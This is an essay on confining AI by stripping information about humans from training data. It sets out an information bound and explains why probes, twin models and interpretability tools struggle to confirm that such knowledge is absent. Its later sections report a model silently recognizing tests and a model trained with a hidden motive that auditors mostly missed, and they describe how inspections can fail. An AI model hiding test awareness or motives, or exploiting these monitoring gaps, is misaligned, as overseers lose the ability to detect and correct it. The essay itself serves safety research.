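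Let W stand for the facts about humans and their world, and C for every choice people made in producing the data, including the program that generates them. R stands for random numbers that have nothing to do with W or C, and D for the finished data, which the program computes from C and R. I(W; D) is the mutual information between the human world and the data. H(C) is the entropy of C, the average number of bits needed to specify the choices. The limit follows in three steps:

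1. Anyone who has C and R can compute D, so D can't reveal more about W than C and R do together: I(W; D) ≤ I(W; C, R). This is a case of the data processing inequality, which says that processing data can't add information about where they came from.
2. The information in C and R is the information in C plus whatever R adds once C is known: I(W; C, R) = I(W; C) + I(W; R | C). The last term is zero because the random numbers have nothing to do with people.
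3. Knowing about humans can at most remove all uncertainty about their choices, so I(W; C) = H(C) − H(C | W) ≤ H(C).

Together, these steps give

I(W; D) ≤ H(C).

Suppose the rules of a game like Go, and any other rules the developer might have chosen, each fit into 300 bytes of code. H(C) is then at most 2,400 bits. Running the program for a billion games doesn't raise this limit, because the games differ only in their random numbers.

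The same limit applies to the finished model if C also includes the choices made in training it. If the training program adds 10,000 bytes, the limit rises to about 82,000 bits.

The scrubbed corpus has no such compact source, because people chose nearly every word. It contains about 30 billion characters, and by a common estimate English carries roughly one bit per character. The limit on what it can reveal about people is therefore about 30 billion bits, some 12 million times as high as for the rules of the game. That is too high to give a developer useful assurance, even though the corpus surely reveals far less about people than the limit allows, since most of the bits describe molecules, cells and stars.

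The limit applies to the amount of information, whatever its subject. Even 2,400 bits could spell out a short paragraph about humans, and singling out one American takes only 28.3 bits. Go is reassuring because almost all of its rules specify the board, the moves and the captures. A learner might guess from the contest between two sides that the game's makers know about rivalry, which is level 2 at most. It could probably infer a little more from chess, since exceptions such as castling look like changes that somebody made to an older game.

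The limit is also an average over everything the developer might have chosen, so one very unusual set of rules could reveal more. For a single set of rules, a closer measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces them. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a constant, but the constant can matter for a program of a few hundred bytes. A language that people designed with board games in mind, for example, would make the program misleadingly short.

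### How short rules can teach a lot

Data from such short rules can teach a model a lot. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from their rules alone, reached superhuman strength, and its models are large. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard information theory nevertheless appears to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because anyone with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules.

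Epiplexity measures how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and shapes emerge that move and interact in predictable ways. A learner with unlimited computing power could simply run the rules, but a weaker one does better if it learns what kinds of shapes there are and how they behave. Running a short program can therefore give a model a great deal to learn.

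This is consistent with the limit on information about humans. AlphaZero's parameters may contain far more than 2,400 bits of useful structure, but that structure concerns the game. In principle, a developer could train a very capable system on data that reveal hardly anything about the system's makers, as long as the developer needs the system only for problems that short programs can generate.

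### Design choices that add up

One objection in the comments on *Side-channels* is that people make many small decisions even when they write a simple program, and each could add a few bits of information. Number formats are an example. Computers usually store fractions with a limited number of digits, so adding a long list in a different order can give a slightly different total. If eight processors each add up an eighth of the list, the rounding errors can reveal that the work was split this way. Other clues include how many digits the format keeps, how it treats extremely small numbers, and whether it distinguishes zero from minus zero.

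Davidad replies that many of these choices would be natural for anyone. Early computers such as ENIAC used decimal numbers, but manufacturers all moved to binary, which he takes as some evidence that other beings would too. He expects at least 10% of alien computers to treat extremely small numbers as ours do. He agrees that developers should filter out some of the more arbitrary details, such as the data that certain processors attach to invalid results.

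If 10% of alien designers would make the same choice, seeing it provides at most about 3.3 bits of evidence against the rest. Ten independent choices would provide up to about 33 bits. That could help a program guess what kind of computer it runs on, which was the commenter's worry, but it would reveal little about how people think. A developer can prevent much of this leak by using only whole numbers, which is easy for Go and harder for physics.

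Davidad's simulator involves choices that reveal more. If its programmer sets gravity to 9.81 m/s², the learner gets a good estimate of Earth's gravity. Drawing the strength of gravity at random would hide the number, but a simulator in which everything falls towards a flat floor still suggests that its makers live on the surface of something large. Using objects between a few centimetres and a few metres across also reveals something about the makers. A developer could randomize these choices too, but only after recognizing them as choices. The information limit still applies if they don't, because it covers the whole program, including the parts nobody thought to randomize. However, the limit gets weaker as the simulation becomes more realistic and its program gets longer. If the source code took up a megabyte, the limit would be eight million bits.

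Using a language model to generate the data would defeat the purpose, because C would then include the model's parameters, which summarize an enormous amount of human writing.

### What the condition rules out

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a post from December 2022, takes davidad's argument further. Boxing means confining an AI so that it can't affect or observe the outside world. The post puts the probability of an AI learning virology at zero if nobody included it in the data, and predicts no loss of performance. Davidad had predicted no loss of performance only from keeping the computer's behaviour predictable, and he called the choice between careful data and ordinary data "a real tradeoff".

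The tradeoff is severe for most work that people want done. To design a faster processor, a system needs to know how today's factories make chips, and with what tools and materials. It also needs examples of the software the chip will run and a description of what counts as a working chip, ideally with a chance to discuss compromises. All of this would be different in the octopus universe. To build the factory too, the system would have to negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Perhaps only narrow puzzles within the job meet the condition, such as arranging randomly generated components so that the wires between them are short.

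Economic data also carry information about physics and people. The chemical industry would make different products if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, and the clothing industry would be almost unrecognizable if people lived underwater. The post's author later accepted that lost performance might be a big concern, but still wanted experiments on how much a confined system can do.

A developer who wanted to hide humans but not physics could relax the condition and require only that the data be equally likely no matter who in our universe had built the AI. Calculations of how molecules behave could then qualify, because their results follow from the laws of quantum mechanics. The choice of molecules would still matter. Calculations covering every possible molecule up to a certain size would reveal very little about the AI's makers, but calculations focused on likely medicines would reveal a lot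 about their bodies.

This weaker condition seems the most promising compromise, and it would cover some of the problems Hubinger had in mind for STEM AI. It still excludes the experiments that chemists use to check their calculations, and most of biology. Data on mice, for example, can't be computed from the laws of physics, so they have to come from observation, and people leave traces in observed data. Because real chemistry shows which kinds of life are possible, a learner could also begin to narrow down its makers' biochemistry, even without any evidence that they exist.

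The limit also excludes information the model later gets from its users. A thousand problem statements of 1,000 bytes each could contain up to eight million bits, though most of those bits would describe the problems themselves.

### Why nobody can measure the leak directly

A developer who trains on human papers anyway can't rely on the limit and has to measure what the model learned. Mutual information is unsuitable for this if humans are the same in every case under consideration, because it measures how data vary as the world varies. There is then no uncertainty about humans to reduce, so the mutual information is zero, even for an encyclopedia of human behaviour.

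To get a meaningful measure of how much information training data carries about humans, researchers would have to repeat the whole process in many worlds with different humans and compare the results. They can vary some narrow facts, as Huang and colleagues did with the share of female patients in their medical conversations. But there is no way to do the same for how long humans sleep, because that would require something like a million physics papers by people who sleep two hours a night.

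The comments on *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* discuss this problem for a proposed method of training a model to remain ignorant. A second program, the adversary, tries to extract a forbidden fact from the model's internal activity, and training adjusts the model until the adversary fails. This works if the adversary has no other way to learn the fact. But a developer would have to teach the adversary about humans by training it to answer questions about them, and it could then answer correctly from its own knowledge. Limiting the adversary's training or computing power would reduce that problem, but the model might then hold the knowledge in a form too obscure for the adversary to find.

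### Asking, probing and comparing

The simplest test is to question the model, but a failure to answer doesn't show that the training data carried no information about humans. A model trained only on papers may have learned something about people but lack the words to express it. Or it may not have learned to answer questions, like talkie before its chat training. Questions can also give the model information. "How long do your makers sleep?" reveals that it has makers and that they sleep. A developer should therefore question a copy of the model and delete the copy afterwards.

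The developer can avoid some of these problems by measuring how well the model predicts text about people, as Rathi and Radford did for medical text. But a model might predict such text badly because the style is unfamiliar, even if it has learned a lot about its makers from rounding habits and choices of reagents.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal activity, so it doesn't require the model to answer questions. But to train one, researchers need examples in which the fact varies. They could train a probe to identify which laboratory wrote a paper, since the papers come from different laboratories, but they couldn't train one in the same way to detect whether the makers have ten fingers, because the corpus contains no papers by makers with eight.

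Even when the fact varies, a probe's result can mislead in either direction. A powerful probe may work out the answer itself from details of the text that the model only passes along. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on an untrained model. A weak probe may miss knowledge that the model spreads over many components or combines only when needed.

Developers could also train a twin of the scrubbed model, with the same design and starting parameters, on the unscrubbed papers. They would identify the parts of the twin's internal activity that respond to people and look for counterparts in the scrubbed model. They could also give both models the same text about people and compare how quickly they learn from it. If the scrubbed model learned much more slowly, the scrubbing must have removed something useful.

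But a large difference shows only that the scrubbed model contains less information about humans than its twin, and it could still contain some. It might also represent people in a way the twin doesn't, for instance as an unusual relative of the mouse, or as whatever causes papers to favour certain temperatures. In that case, a search for the twin's concept of a person would miss it.

Such a search also depends on a good inventory of what each model represents. Sparse autoencoders, the tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical words, can produce one, but with gaps. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the effect of replacing a model's internal activity at one layer with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Converting lost accuracy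 into computing power is difficult, and newer tools may lose less. Still, what the reconstruction left out could have included knowledge of people.

### What the newest tools can find

Interpretability researchers have recently built transparency tools that describe a model's activity in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces one made of two language models. The first turns a snapshot of another model's internal activity into a written explanation, and the second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which pushes the first model to write informative explanations.

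These explanations show why questioning a model or reading its output isn't enough. In one test of whether Anthropic's model Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the explanations suggested that Claude recognized it was being tested, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and less than 1% in ordinary conversations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the explanations also mention traits of users, such as sex or occupation, that a model could infer from context. An inspector of the scrubbed model would want to find this kind of inferred knowledge.

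However, the tool is much better at finding some hidden knowledge than at showing there is none. Anthropic tested it on a version of Claude trained to have a secret motive, which caused dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data that had instilled the motive, auditors identified it 12% to 15% of the time with the tool, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Even with the tool, they missed it in at least 85% of attempts.

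Suppose an inspection for knowledge of humans had the same 15% chance of success and never raised a false alarm. A developer who initially saw a 50% chance that the model had such knowledge should still see a 46% chance after a clean result. Lowering that to 10% would take an inspection that catches nearly 90% of cases, or about fourteen independent inspections that each catch 15%. Repeating one method wouldn't make the inspections independent, because it would tend to miss the same things each time. Knowledge of humans may be easier or harder to find than a planted motive, so this calculation only illustrates how little a clean result can lower the estimated probability.

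The explanations can also be wrong. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods. The compute required is another obstacle, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for each snapshot and an inspector searching for any trace of people would want to examine many snapshots.

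The tool would also be harder to use on the isolated learner. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that both halves of the tool start as copies of the model under study, and a copy of a model that has never read about humans has no words for them. It might describe an idea about its makers in terms of mice or measurement errors, which the inspector would have to recognize as being about humans. Starting from an ordinary language model would supply the words but might also introduce ideas about humans that the learner never had.

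Better tools keep finding things that older ones missed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described an improved lens, a tool that lists the concepts active in the middle of a model's computation. It sorts the model's internal states into groups, fits a separate reading method to each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. On their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses did. A model that passed inspection with an earlier lens might fail with the new one.

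Proving that training data carries no information about humans would require a nearly complete account of what a model computes, and the leading research teams have turned away from that goal for now. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, but it now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

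Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that read their internal activity, but Lindsey considers these tools too unreliable to be the main safeguard. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

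These doubts concern models trained on ordinary text, where inspectors at least know what a concept of a person looks like. Inspectors may also not need a proof. A tool that often detects planning about people would be useful for checking a model that shouldn't be capable of it, even if the tool sometimes missed it. But a developer who kept discarding models that failed inspection and training new ones would eventually get one that passed, perhaps only because its knowledge of humans took a form the tool couldn't detect.
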